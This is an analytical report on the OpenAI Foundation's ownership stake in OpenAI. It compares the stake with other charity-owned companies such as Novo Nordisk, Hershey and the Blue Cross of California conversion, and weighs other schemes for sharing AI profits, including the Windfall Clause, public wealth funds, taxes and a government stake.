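The Foundation told applicants to the second People-First fund that their choice of AI tools would not affect its decisions. Recipients can use any company's product or none. This is a meaningful protection, and any direct sales to recipients would be tiny. If all 163 recipients spent a tenth of their grants on OpenAI's products, the company would receive $5 million, or 0.01 percent of its annualized revenue.

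The indirect benefits to OpenAI could be larger. Applicants had to be interested in AI, so the fund encourages the use of AI in general, and OpenAI will probably gain many of the new users because it makes the best-known chatbot. The grants also earn OpenAI goodwill among the kinds of organizations that have criticized it. Several recipients are newsrooms, which may one day have to report on the company. An unrestricted grant gives the donor little control over what they publish, but a nonprofit that hopes for a second grant still has a reason to soften its criticism.

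The company's own giving is more closely tied to its products. *OpenAI Commits $10 Million to Lenfest AI Program* (Blake, 2026) reported that the company would give $5 million in cash and up to $5 million in software credits to a program that places AI specialists in newsrooms. The credits cost OpenAI less than their face value if it has computing power to spare, and newsrooms learn to use its tools by spending them. The Foundation's first People-First fund also gave money to the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, which runs the program, to train local journalists. Each gift may be worthwhile, but together they make it hard to tell the charity's work from the company's marketing.

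A useful test of any grant is whether it would still make sense if the recipient used only a rival's AI. A trial of the shingles vaccine and an open dataset that Google's researchers can download both pass easily. The hepatitis C and cities programs could pass or fail. Both depend on AI tools, and the company must give the Foundation its models for free. If the Foundation shares those models, health departments and city governments could build their services around them and later become paying customers. Public contracts that let partners choose and switch suppliers would largely remove that worry.

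Siddarth and Zaremba proposed exploring taxes on capital and on unusually high profits, which could lower the value of OpenAI's shares and therefore of the Foundation's own assets. A large grant to independent researchers studying those taxes would be good evidence that the Foundation is willing to fund ideas that might cost the company money, but it doesn't seem to have announced one.

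## How the stake compares with other charities that own companies

Charities have controlled large companies for decades, sometimes with less than a third of the shares. The OpenAI Foundation's combination of a minority stake and control of the board is fairly ordinary compared with four of these charities. But its board overlaps with the company's far more than usual, and it has so far paid out a smaller share of its assets than the Danish foundation most like it. The closest legal precedent is a Californian health insurer that became a for-profit company in the 1990s. The charity that received the insurer's shares sold all of them within five years.

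### Four other charities

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, a Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, and Novonesis, which makes enzymes. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German foundation, owns most of the engineering company Bosch. A trust set up for the Milton Hershey School controls the US chocolate maker Hershey. The California HealthCare Foundation received most of the shares in WellPoint, the for-profit successor to Blue Cross of California.

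Most of the figures below come from the organizations' own reports, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*, Hershey's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* and the California HealthCare Foundation's *Health Care in California*.

| Charity | Share of the company | Votes | Directors in common | Yearly payout | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, late 2026 | 22–23% | Appoints every director | All nine company directors | Several hundred million dollars in eight months, or 0.2–0.3% of assets | So far, mostly US research institutions and nonprofits |
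| Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025 | 28.1% | 77.3% | One, who chairs both boards | DKK 7.7 billion ($1.2 billion), or 1.1% of assets | Mainly Danish and Nordic universities and hospitals |
| Robert Bosch Stiftung, 2025 | 94% | None | Charity doesn't choose the directors | About €195 million | Health, education and global projects |
| Milton Hershey School Trust, 2026 | 28.0% | 79.0% | Three of the company's 11, including its chair | The school's costs | One school for disadvantaged children |
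| California HealthCare Foundation, 1996–2001 | 80%, falling to zero | With a separate trustee | None listed in 2001 | $35 million in grants, or 4.5% of net assets | Californians, especially the uninsured |

The Novo row covers Novo Nordisk only. In Novonesis, the Foundation has 25.5 percent of the shares and 63.4 percent of the votes.

### Control with a minority of the shares

Novo Nordisk and Hershey both have two classes of shares, which lets a charity keep control while the company sells a lot of stock to outsiders. At Novo Nordisk, each A share carries ten votes and each B share carries one, according to Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group*. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns its investments through Novo Holdings, which has all the A shares. If a company has 25 ten-vote shares and 75 one-vote shares, the owner of the 25 ten-vote shares has a quarter of the capital but 250 of the 325 votes,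 or 77 percent.

OpenAI's Class N stock also gives a charity control of a company, but the older arrangements tie control more closely to ownership. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles require it to keep a controlling interest in both companies. At Hershey, the trust's ten-vote shares become ordinary shares if the trust owns less than 15 percent of the company's shares. Hershey also needs the trust's approval to issue stock that would end the trust's voting majority.

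The Hershey trust could still cut its holding from 28 to 15 percent by converting ten-vote shares into ordinary ones and selling them. At the share price at the end of 2025, the sale would raise about $4.8 billion and leave the trust with about 64 percent of the votes. The OpenAI Foundation could go further and sell all its ordinary shares without losing its Class N powers.

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation showed that a charity can use its votes against a company's directors. Novo Nordisk was struggling in its main markets, and in May its board announced a change of chief executive after talks with the Foundation. In October several directors said they would leave because they disagreed about who should sit on the board. On 14 November shareholders elected a new board, chaired by Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former company executive who also chairs the Foundation.

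OpenAI's nonprofit board tried something similar in 2023 and failed within days. Novo's case is good evidence that a charity can have real control over a very large company. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation was acting as a worried shareholder that wanted growth to recover, and it is unclear whether it would have pushed as hard for a decision that cost the company money.

### How far the boards overlap

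Sørensen's two roles break the Novo group's own governance principles, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation's annual report acknowledges. He plans to leave the company's board within two or three years, once he has found a successor and helped the new managers carry out their plans. He also gave up the chair of Novo Holdings when he took the new post. Bret Taylor also chairs both of OpenAI's boards, but this is the normal arrangement there, and OpenAI has announced no end date for it.

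Sørensen was the only one of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's ten directors on Novo Nordisk's board at the end of 2025. Two others held senior positions at Novo Holdings, and three were employees of the two companies, chosen to represent the staff. So the Foundation has many ties to its companies, but most of its directors don't have to review decisions they already approved on another board.

Danish foundations that own companies also have to disclose more. They must follow a set of governance recommendations or explain in their annual reports why they haven't. The Novo Nordisk Foundation files a list of grant recipients and the amount each received alongside its annual report. In 2025 it had 18 committees with outside members to assess applications and award grants. It gave DKK 3.1 billion, or 28 percent of its awards, through open competitions in which 16 percent of applicants succeeded.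 The OpenAI Foundation has neither held open competitions nor published individual grant amounts for most of its money.

### How much money reaches the charity

The Novo Nordisk Foundation doesn't need to sell its stake to make grants. Its companies provided DKK 15.4 billion of income in 2025, twice what the Foundation paid out, according to Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025*. The Foundation can also raise cash when Novo Nordisk buys back its own shares, and its percentage stake stays the same if it sells in the same proportion as other shareholders. Novo Holdings made a gain of DKK 10.1 billion from selling Novo Nordisk shares in 2024 and still held 28.1 percent of the company at the end of that year.

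Even so, the Novo Nordisk Foundation pays out a modest share of its assets. Novo Holdings managed DKK 694 billion ($107 billion) at the end of 2025, so a 5 percent payout, the US benchmark for private foundations, would have been about DKK 35 billion. The Foundation paid out DKK 7.7 billion and awarded DKK 10.9 billion, with the awards equal to 1.6 percent of assets. The OpenAI Foundation's approvals in 2026 ran at a yearly rate of 0.9 percent of its assets. Its rate in its first year of large grants is therefore closer to Novo's than to the US benchmark, although Novo's rate is higher partly because its assets had just shrunk.

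*Novo Holdings sees assets shrink by a 3rd* (Fierce Biotech, 2026) reported that the assets Novo Holdings manages for the Novo Nordisk Foundation fell by 34 percent in one year, mainly because Novo Nordisk's share price dropped. The foundation's net grant awards still rose by 34 percent, from DKK 8.1 billion to DKK 10.8 billion. It could increase them because about a third of the assets, worth DKK 238 billion, were in other investments, and because Novo Nordisk was still paying dividends. If OpenAI's shares fell by a third, the OpenAI Foundation would have neither other investments nor dividends to draw on.

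A charity may receive little from a very large stake, as the Bosch case shows. The Robert Bosch Stiftung (2026) owns 94 percent of the company and is funded by its dividends, but a separate body, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, holds the voting rights. Bosch says Industrietreuhand's task is to safeguard the company's long-term existence and financial independence. It also says the arrangement lets the company plan far ahead and invest heavily in its future. The Stiftung says the split also keeps its charitable work clearly separate from the business.

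Since 1964 the charity has spent more than €2.7 billion, an average of roughly €44 million a year. In 2025 it spent about €195 million, most of it on health (Robert Bosch Stiftung, 2026). Bosch isn't listed, so its shares have no market price, but if the whole company were worth €50 billion, the 2025 spending would be about 0.4 percent of the value of the charity's stake. The rest of the company's profit stays in the business or goes to reserves, and the charity has no votes it could use to demand a larger dividend.

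OpenAI's structure is roughly the reverse, because its charity has the control rights and private investors have most of the capital. But the effect on payouts could be similar. A charity without votes can't insist on more money, and one with control may choose not to if its directors also run the company.

### When a charity's own board is the problem

Milton and Catherine Hershey set up their trust in 1909 to benefit only the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania. In 2002 the trust's board tried to sell the Hershey company to diversify the trust's holdings. Pennsylvania's attorney general won a court order that stopped the sale, to protect the company's town as much as the school.

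In a later dispute, state officials complained about the trust directors' pay, length of service and possible conflicts of interest. In July 2016, after months of infighting, the board agreed in principle to change how it ran the trust, avoiding a court case, according to a Reuters report in Fortune (2016). The trust was then worth $12 billion and had just turned down a $23 billion offer for Hershey from Mondelez, reportedly because the price was too low. Fortune (2016) reported that two-thirds of the trust's investments were still in Hershey stock and that some financial experts thought it should diversify.

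The Hershey trust had a precise purpose and one group of children to serve, yet the state still had to correct its directors. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, so neglect by its directors would be much harder to notice. Hershey also shows that an attorney general's intervention may help local interests more than the charity. In 2002, the state prevented a sale that would have reduced the trust's dependence on one company. California's terms for OpenAI include conditions about its headquarters, which could create the same kind of conflict.

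The trust's representatives now hold three of the 11 seats on Hershey's board. The company says this lets other directors hear the trust's views and lets the trust oversee its investment. OpenAI makes a similar argument for sharing directors, but Hershey achieves both aims with trust representatives in about a quarter of the seats.

### Blue Cross of California

KPBS (2025) reported that critics of OpenAI's restructuring cited Blue Cross of California as their precedent. In 1993, the nonprofit insurer moved most of its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, and state regulators approved the move without requiring it to give anything to charity. According to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004), the state's Department of Corporations later decided that the transaction had failed to protect the charitable assets and reopened the matter. Blue Cross offered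 $100 million, but the commissioner, Gary Mendoza, refused and hired independent consultants to value the company.

The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that by late 1994 the proposed foundation was worth more than $2 billion, and that community groups came to a public meeting to comment on it. The final settlement was $3.2 billion, which Governing describes as the company's full market value. The fight took up nearly all of Mendoza's three years in office.

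The settlement created two charities, the California HealthCare Foundation and the California Endowment. In 1996 the foundation received 80 percent of WellPoint's shares, with instructions to sell them and give 80 percent of the proceeds to the endowment. The foundation placed shares in a voting trust under its *Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* (1997). The trustee, the Wilmington Trust Company, held the voting rights, while the foundation kept the economic benefit.

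The sales went quickly. The foundation sold 13.5 million shares for about $1.07 billion in the year to February 2000 and the last 4.4 million for $438 million the following year. The Endowment netted $2.5 billion in total. If the OpenAI Foundation sold 1 percent of the company every three months, the usual limit for a controlling shareholder when trading is light, it would need nearly six years to sell its stake.

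The California HealthCare Foundation had to meet the payout rule for private foundations, even though its tax category was exempt. Transfers to the Endowment could count toward the requirement, which made it easier to meet in the early years. Still, California has a precedent for holding a converted nonprofit's charity to a payout requirement that its tax status doesn't impose, and the memorandum with OpenAI contains no such requirement.

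The two cases differ in ways that help OpenAI's side of the argument. California law required nonprofit health insurers to give charity the value of any assets they converted, in return for past tax breaks. No equivalent statute applied to OpenAI. It also had investors with existing claims on its profits, so an 80 percent stake isn't a fair standard for judging its 26 percent. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the health charities kept no control of the company.

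The history of the negotiation does apply to OpenAI. The first offer was about 3 percent of what the charities eventually received. An official got the rest by insisting on an independent valuation, even after the state had approved the restructuring. The California Endowment still has more than $3 billion and is the state's largest private health foundation. It signed the 2025 petition asking California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, according to the Economic Security Project. Monica Lozano, whom OpenAI later appointed to its Nonprofit Commission, was on the California HealthCare Foundation's board in 2001.

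An older study, the USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy's *Health Philanthropy*, counted more than 20 California foundations created by health conversions, with over $7 billion in assets. Other states did less well. In Colorado, Blue Cross accepted $155 million from the insurer Anthem after WellPoint withdrew a $266 million offer. Community Catalyst reports that an earlier loan agreement would have given Anthem half the difference if Colorado had taken a higher bid.

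In Colorado, the governor wanted to appoint the resulting foundation's directors without any community process, and consumer groups objected. The two sides settled on a seven-member community committee that nominates three people for each vacancy, and the governor must choose one of them. OpenAI's Foundation could adopt a version of this for some of its board seats without giving up any shares or control.

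### What research says about foundation-owned companies

Economists call charities that own businesses industrial foundations. They are common in Denmark, and much of the research comes from Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues. In theory, foundation-owned companies should do badly. Nobody in charge of the foundation gets richer when the company does well, and no outsider can take over a poorly run company if the foundation refuses to sell.

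*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did no worse than other listed companies on accounting profits or risk-adjusted stock returns. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018) used Danish data to study time horizons and found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than companies with other kinds of owners.

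These comparisons are between companies that already had different owners, so they can't show that the foundations caused the results. A founder is more likely to leave a foundation a healthy company than a failing one. The survival result is also hard to interpret, because companies often disappear from the data when a rival buys them. A foundation that never sells therefore raises its company's measured survival, even when a sale would have raised more for charity.

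The finding most relevant to OpenAI is that foundation-owned companies in Denmark performed better when their leadership was more separate from the foundation's. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) reports this from a study of 113 such companies between 2003 and 2008. The paper's explanation is that directors who stand apart from the business judge its results more objectively, as an outside owner would. The evidence isn't conclusive, because successful companies may find it easier to support two separate boards. But it points against the OpenAI Foundation and its company sharing nine directors, even on commercial grounds, where OpenAI's case for a shared board should be strongest.

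None of this work provides much evidence about who gains. A foundation could own a profitable, long-lived company and spend very little of the proceeds, or spend them all in one town.

### Why OpenAI may turn out differently

Most of these companies were established and profitable during those years. Novo Nordisk made a net profit of DKK 102 billion in 2025, about $16 billion, while OpenAI made a large loss. A foundation that receives steady dividends can keep its shares and still make grants every year, but the OpenAI Foundation has no such income.

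A growing company also dilutes its owners when it issues new shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's board has to set money aside so that the Foundation can buy new shares its companies issue, when the board thinks this necessary. If OpenAI sold $100 billion of new shares, the OpenAI Foundation would have to buy $23 billion of them to keep a 23 percent stake. It has far less cash than that, and selling old shares to pay for new ones would not increase its holding.

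Denmark has long supervised foundations that own companies. Such foundations are rare in the United States because the law limits how much of a business a private foundation can own. California and Delaware therefore have few American examples to draw on in overseeing the OpenAI Foundation's stake, and OpenAI is worth more than ten times the Novo Nordisk Foundation's total assets.

A charity can own a young business as well as a mature one. Novo dates back to 1922, when the scientist August Krogh obtained the rights to make insulin in Scandinavia, and it has since grown under foundation control into one of Europe's largest companies. But that growth took about a century, and OpenAI's leaders expect AI to change the economy much sooner.

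## How to judge whether the gains are widely spread

About $23 of each $100 added to OpenAI's value goes to the Foundation, and the rest goes to Microsoft, other investors and the company's staff. If the Foundation divided its wealth among everyone, each person would get a small sum, so to help large numbers of people it has to pay for things many of them can use, such as a cheap treatment. Nobody outside its board has a right to any of the money or a vote on how to spend it. Some other ways of sharing AI profits would give people such a right, though most would pay only the citizens of one country.

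### Who owns the gain

At closing, the Foundation stood to gain $26 of each $100 rise in the company's value, but new share sales have since reduced that amount. Microsoft reported a stake of about 25 percent in its annual report for the year to June 2026. The same dilution would have taken the Foundation to about 24 percent, which fits the estimate based on the spring funding round. The November round had reached $15 billion by the 12th, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). After that round and SoftBank's later payments, the Foundation should have about 23 percent and Microsoft about 24 percent.

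| Owner | Share of each $100 gain at closing | Share in late 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $26 | $23 |
| Microsoft | $27 | $24 |
| SoftBank | $11 | $13 |
| Current and former staff | perhaps $20 | perhaps $18 |
| Other investors | perhaps $16 | perhaps $22 |

The table leaves out the Foundation's warrant. The staff figures are the least reliable because they rest on an unofficial ownership breakdown that circulated in April 2026. Longport's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* reports that this breakdown gave current and former employees about 20 percent, and The VC Corner reports that it was labeled "estimated/reconstructed". The late 2026 staff figure also assumes that staff have received no new shares since then, so it may be too low.

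The same unofficial table listed the chipmaker Nvidia at 3.5 percent and Amazon at 4.7 percent. Amazon's figure looks too high for now, because the $15 billion it agreed to pay up front would have bought less than 2 percent.

Many of these owners are companies with their own shareholders. Microsoft's $24 belongs partly to pension funds and index funds that invest for millions of savers, so more people share in it than appear on the list of owners, but they don't share in it evenly. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of US households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold.

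A few individuals have also been able to invest directly. According to *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an anonymous web page, OpenAI raised $3 billion from individuals in the spring through banks and the fund manager ARK Invest, for about 0.4 percent of the company. A stock market listing would let far more people buy shares, but they would pay the market price and share only in later gains.

Microsoft also earns money from OpenAI without selling its shares or receiving dividends. It recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about twice the $11.9 billion it had invested by then. Much of that revenue presumably covers the cost of supplying computing, so only part of it is profit, but OpenAI pays it before any shareholder, including the Foundation, gets a return.

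### What staff and Altman have gained

In the October 2025 share sale, more than 600 current and former employees received about $6.6 billion, an average of roughly $11 million each. The total is more than six times what the Foundation reportedly approved in grants in 2026. The company had authorized sales of up to $10.3 billion, according to *Leaked Cap Table*, which also puts average pay at OpenAI at $1.5 million a year.

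The shares staff still own are worth much more. If staff hold 18 percent of the company, their stake was worth about $225 billion at the November 2026 price, compared with about $288 billion for the Foundation's. Probably several thousand people may therefore own nearly four-fifths as much of OpenAI as the charity that is meant to serve everyone.

Some individual holdings are very large. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, joined the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans in September with an estimated fortune of $25.5 billion, according to The Business Index's *Greg Brockman Is Now Worth Eight Times More Than Sam Altman* (2026). That is slightly more than the Foundation's biggest pledge, $25 billion for health and AI resilience.

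Altman still had no direct shares in the autumn of 2026. In *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, Dina (2026) reports an interview in which Altman described a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment. He now regrets not taking stock, because people found the choice strange and trusted him less for it.

Altman could still receive shares before the company goes public. New shares equal to 1 percent of the company would be worth $12.5 billion at the November price, and the Foundation would bear about $2.9 billion of the cost through dilution. It has no veto over executive pay. But whether Altman owns shares makes little difference to how widely the gains are spread, because if he receives none, the Foundation keeps only 23 percent of that value and the other owners keep the rest.

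### What the stake comes to per person

There are about 8.3 billion people in the world and 342 million in the United States. The table shows how much each person would get if the Foundation's shares and warrant, or a 5 percent yearly payout, were divided equally among either population.

| Value of the Foundation's interests | Whole amount, per person alive | 5 percent a year, per person alive | 5 percent a year, per US resident |
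|---|---|---|---|
| $167 billion (end of 2025) | $20 | $1 | $24 |
| $350 billion (roughly November 2026) | $42 | $2 | $51 |
| $1.67 trillion (ten times the 2025 value) | $201 | $10 | $244 |

Even at ten times its 2025 value, the stake would give each person in the world less than a dollar a month. To pay everyone $1,000 a year, the Foundation would need about a thousand times its 2025 wealth. So the stake can't replace lost wages, even if OpenAI does extremely well.

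Equal payments to everyone would be a poor use of the money anyway. At the end of 2025, 5 percent came to $8.4 billion, or about a dollar each. The same money could give $1,000 each to 8.4 million of the world's poorest people, for whom it might be more than a year's income. That would reach about one person in a thousand, but it would change their lives far more than a dollar would.

The better reply to this arithmetic is that grants, unlike cash transfers, can fund research whose benefits are much larger than its cost. Rockefeller Foundation scientists developed a yellow fever vaccine in the 1930s, and health workers have since given hundreds of millions of doses. The vaccine has done people more good than dividing the research budget equally among them would have.

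Suppose the Foundation spends $500 million looking for a treatment, with a one-in-20 chance of success. If the treatment would be worth $1,000 to each of 50 million patients, the average benefit is $2.5 billion, five times the cost:

0.05 × 50 million × $1,000 = $2.5 billion

If only 10 million patients could get the treatment, the average benefit would fall to $500 million and the program would just break even. The number of people who can get a treatment matters as much as whether it works. Most Americans with hepatitis C, for example, remain untreated although a cure exists. The Foundation doesn't seem to have published a general policy on the price or patents of treatments it helps develop.

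Open data, which Taylor named as an early use of the $25 billion, has a similar advantage, because serving one more user costs almost nothing. The Protein Data Bank, a free public archive of protein structures, is a good precedent. Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and released the predictions for anyone to use. But most direct users of such data are researchers and drug companies, and patients benefit later, if someone develops a treatment they can afford.

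So the per-person figures are a fair test of the stake as a source of income but a bad test of it as a source of research. To judge the research, the number of people who received a treatment and the price of that treatment would be more useful than the number of dollars the Foundation granted. Those figures won't be available for the 2026 grants for years.

### Who has a say

A charity could spend money well for billions of people without consulting any of them. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, thinks that is a problem in a democracy. In *Just Giving* (2018) he argues that large foundations are a form of private power with a public subsidy. A company that ignores its customers loses sales, and politicians who ignore voters can lose their seats. A foundation's directors face neither pressure, and the foundation can last forever.

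The Foundation's exemption from tax on its gains is worth far more than the usual subsidy, the tax deduction for rich donors, because OpenAI received relatively little in donations. If an ordinary US company had received the same shares for almost nothing and sold them all at the November price, it would have owed about $60 billion in federal tax, at the 21 percent corporate rate. The Foundation would normally owe nothing. Congress grants the exemption in return for charitable work, so the public has a reasonable claim to know what that work is.

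The OpenAI Foundation's assets came from a charity's claim on a business and were always supposed to benefit the public. No donor earned this fortune and then gave it away, so the common defense of philanthropy, that people may give away their own money as they like, doesn't apply. The Foundation also controls the company, so its directors have power over an important technology as well as over grants.

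Reich doesn't want to abolish foundations, however, and makes one of the better arguments for them. They can pay for long or risky experiments that companies would find unprofitable and elected officials would find hard to defend. If an experiment works, a government can take it over. Trials of off-patent drugs and independent testing of AI models fit this argument well. Worker retraining fits less well, because governments already pay for a lot of it.

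Foundations can also help people whom governments neglect. A Kenyan can't vote in US elections, but AI may affect their job as much as an American's. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could undermine poorer countries' strategy of growing by offering cheap labor. A charity for all of humanity could respond more easily than Congress. So far, though, most of the OpenAI Foundation's known grants have gone to organizations in the United States.

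This defense applies only to foundations that do what governments and markets won't. A board that chose safe, popular causes close to home would have the same power but much less justification for it.

Foundations and donors can give outsiders a say. When John D. Rockefeller sought a federal charter for his foundation in the 1910s, his advisers agreed to cap its assets at $100 million, spend them by a deadline and let public officials veto its directors. The Senate still refused, and New York State chartered the foundation in 1913 without those limits. More recently, the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn asked a panel of 50 residents to decide how to give away €25 million of her inheritance, which they did in 2024.

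The OpenAI Foundation could let a similar panel direct part of its budget. Ordinary citizens would struggle to choose between Alzheimer's laboratories, but they could help decide how much should go to medicine and how much to people who lose their jobs. A panel representing the whole world would be much harder to assemble than one for Austria.

### Other ways to share AI profits

The alternatives differ in who controls the money and whether anyone can demand a payment.

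| Scheme | Who decides | Who gets paid | Is payment a right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Its directors | Organizations they choose | No |
| Windfall Clause | The companies that sign, then whoever distributes the money | Humanity in general | The company owes the money, but no individual can claim a share |
| Public wealth fund, as in Alaska | Elected lawmakers | Residents, equally | Partly, since lawmakers set the amount |
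| Taxes on profits or capital | Elected lawmakers | Whoever the government's budget supports | Only where a law creates a benefit |
| Shares for citizens | Lawmakers at first, then each owner | Every citizen | Yes, to the shares, though not to a fixed income |
| OpenAI's 5 percent proposal | The company and the US government | A US government fund | Not settled |

The **Windfall Clause**, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Their sample schedule works like income tax brackets. A company owes nothing on yearly profits below 0.1 percent of the world's economic output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, and 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent of output.

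World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the first dollar would fall due at about $120 billion of profit. Microsoft earned $133.7 billion in the year to June 2026 and would have owed between $100 million and $200 million. A company that earned $2 trillion would owe:

1% × ($1.2 trillion − $0.12 trillion) + 20% × ($2 trillion − $1.2 trillion) = about $171 billion

That is about $20 for each person alive. The Foundation's 23 percent claim on the same profits would be $460 billion, so its stake is nominally more generous. But a company under the clause must hand over the money every year, whereas OpenAI can reinvest its profits and the Foundation can hold its shares. The clause would also cover every company that signed it, though no leading AI company seems to have done so.

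*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a safety argument for rivals to share profits with each other. In its model, companies release AGI too early because the winner takes nearly everything, and they stop doing so if two rivals share the prize equally. A clause that gave the money to the public instead might not slow the race much, because the losing company would still get nothing.

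Alaska's public wealth fund invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2025 the fund held a little over $80 billion, about half the Foundation's wealth that year, and paid $1,000 each to only around 600,000 people. The Foundation would need about $6.8 trillion to pay every US resident $1,000 a year from a 5 percent payout, and OpenAI would have to be worth around $30 trillion for the Foundation's stake to reach that amount.

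Alaskans' right to the dividend is limited. The governor cut it by about half in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Residents who dislike such a decision can at least vote against the people who made it.

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) sketches an AI version of such a fund. Companies that received large public research grants, government contracts or publicly funded computing would hand over ownership units in return. The fund would also receive part of a separate levy. Its returns would pay all citizens an equal cash dividend and fund education, public services and help for workers changing jobs. Tying ownership to public support gives the government some bargaining power, but a company that needed no public help could stay out.

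**Taxes.** A tax on profits or capital applies to every profitable company in a country, whether or not its founders give to charity. Taxes may already have done more than the Foundation. If the employees who sold $6.6 billion of OpenAI shares paid an average of 20 percent in tax, governments collected about $1.3 billion, compared with the $1 billion in grants the Foundation approved in 2026. But that tax money went into general budgets, and nobody promised to spend it on people harmed by AI.

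A profit tax alone could also miss much of the gain. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which skilled workers build the AI, and finds that total output can rise while wages fall for workers who compete with AI. To leave everyone better off, the government in this model has to tax the workers who build AI as well as profits. OpenAI's staff may hold almost as much of the company as the Foundation does, so much of the gain from its AI could likewise go to the people who build it.

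Companies might respond to higher taxes by moving abroad. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses one answer, which is to base each company's contribution on its sales within the country. A company with many customers in Brazil would then owe Brazil money wherever it had its headquarters. This would help countries that use AI but don't build it, though a poor country with few paying customers would still collect little.

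**Shares for citizens.** The same paper describes Garman's (2025) proposal that large companies transfer part of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Payments would rise automatically as the country's capital grew. In one of the paper's long-run scenarios, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, so how widely people own it determines how equal incomes are.

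Altman proposed something similar in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large US companies would give a national fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their value each year, and every adult citizen would receive shares and cash. After ten years of new shares at that rate, the fund and the citizens would have received about 22 percent of each company, close to the Foundation's current share of OpenAI.

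Shares are the strongest right in the table, since a citizen who owns them doesn't depend on a board or a yearly vote. But citizens can lose them by selling. Russia gave its citizens privatization vouchers in 1992, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who built up large holdings. A ban on sales would prevent that, but it would also stop people who urgently needed cash from selling their shares to get it.

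### What OpenAI has proposed

OpenAI first raised the idea of a government stake with the White House in 2025 or earlier, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). By July 2026 its executives had suggested 5 percent, but talks were still at an early stage. President Trump said such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing". The stake might need an act of Congress, and there seems to be no public agreement yet.

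Altman argued that giving the government a 5% stake in OpenAI would be the best way to share the benefits of AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Floats Giving Government 5% Share in Company* (2026). The argument is odd because he is a director of the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns more than four times as much of the company for much the same purpose. It makes more sense if he thinks people will trust a public fund more than a charity, or if other AI companies join in.

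dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026) reported that the shares would go to a US sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. At the November valuation, they would be worth about $183 per US resident, and a 5 percent annual payout would be about $9 each. It is unclear whether residents would receive a dividend or the government would spend the money. People in other countries would presumably get nothing.

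A government that owned part of OpenAI would also have a financial reason to be lenient with it, because strict safety rules or a higher profits tax could reduce the value of the government's shares. The Foundation has the same conflict when it decides whether to delay a model, but it doesn't write the laws for the whole industry.

Some politicians want the public to own much more. Senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI companies have profited from publicly funded research (Torres, 2026, *OpenAI Offers US Government a 5% Equity Stake*). A larger stake would raise more money but worsen the government's conflict of interest.

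In June 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed to go public, Altman published a post arguing that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). But wide access to AI is a different goal from wide ownership of AI companies, since a billion people could use ChatGPT every week while a few thousand collected most of the profit.

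### Gains made at other companies

The Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, but many of the gains from AI go elsewhere. Deutscher reported in November that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hopes to be valued at $1.5 trillion when it goes public, though one Anthropic shareholder suggested a figure closer to $1 trillion. The OpenAI Foundation isn't known to own a stake in Anthropic.

Chipmakers and data-center companies profit whichever AI company wins. By July 2026 OpenAI had committed to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centers, over half of its November valuation. If that spending enriches suppliers but leaves OpenAI with little profit, the Foundation will get little of the benefit.

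Obsolete noted that Nvidia alone was worth nearly $5 trillion in October 2025. At that price, 5 percent of Nvidia would be worth almost $250 billion, not much less than all the Foundation's OpenAI shares in November 2026. If Anthropic is worth between $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion, the Foundation's shares are about 4 percent of the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Including Google, Microsoft and the other large AI companies would lower that percentage.
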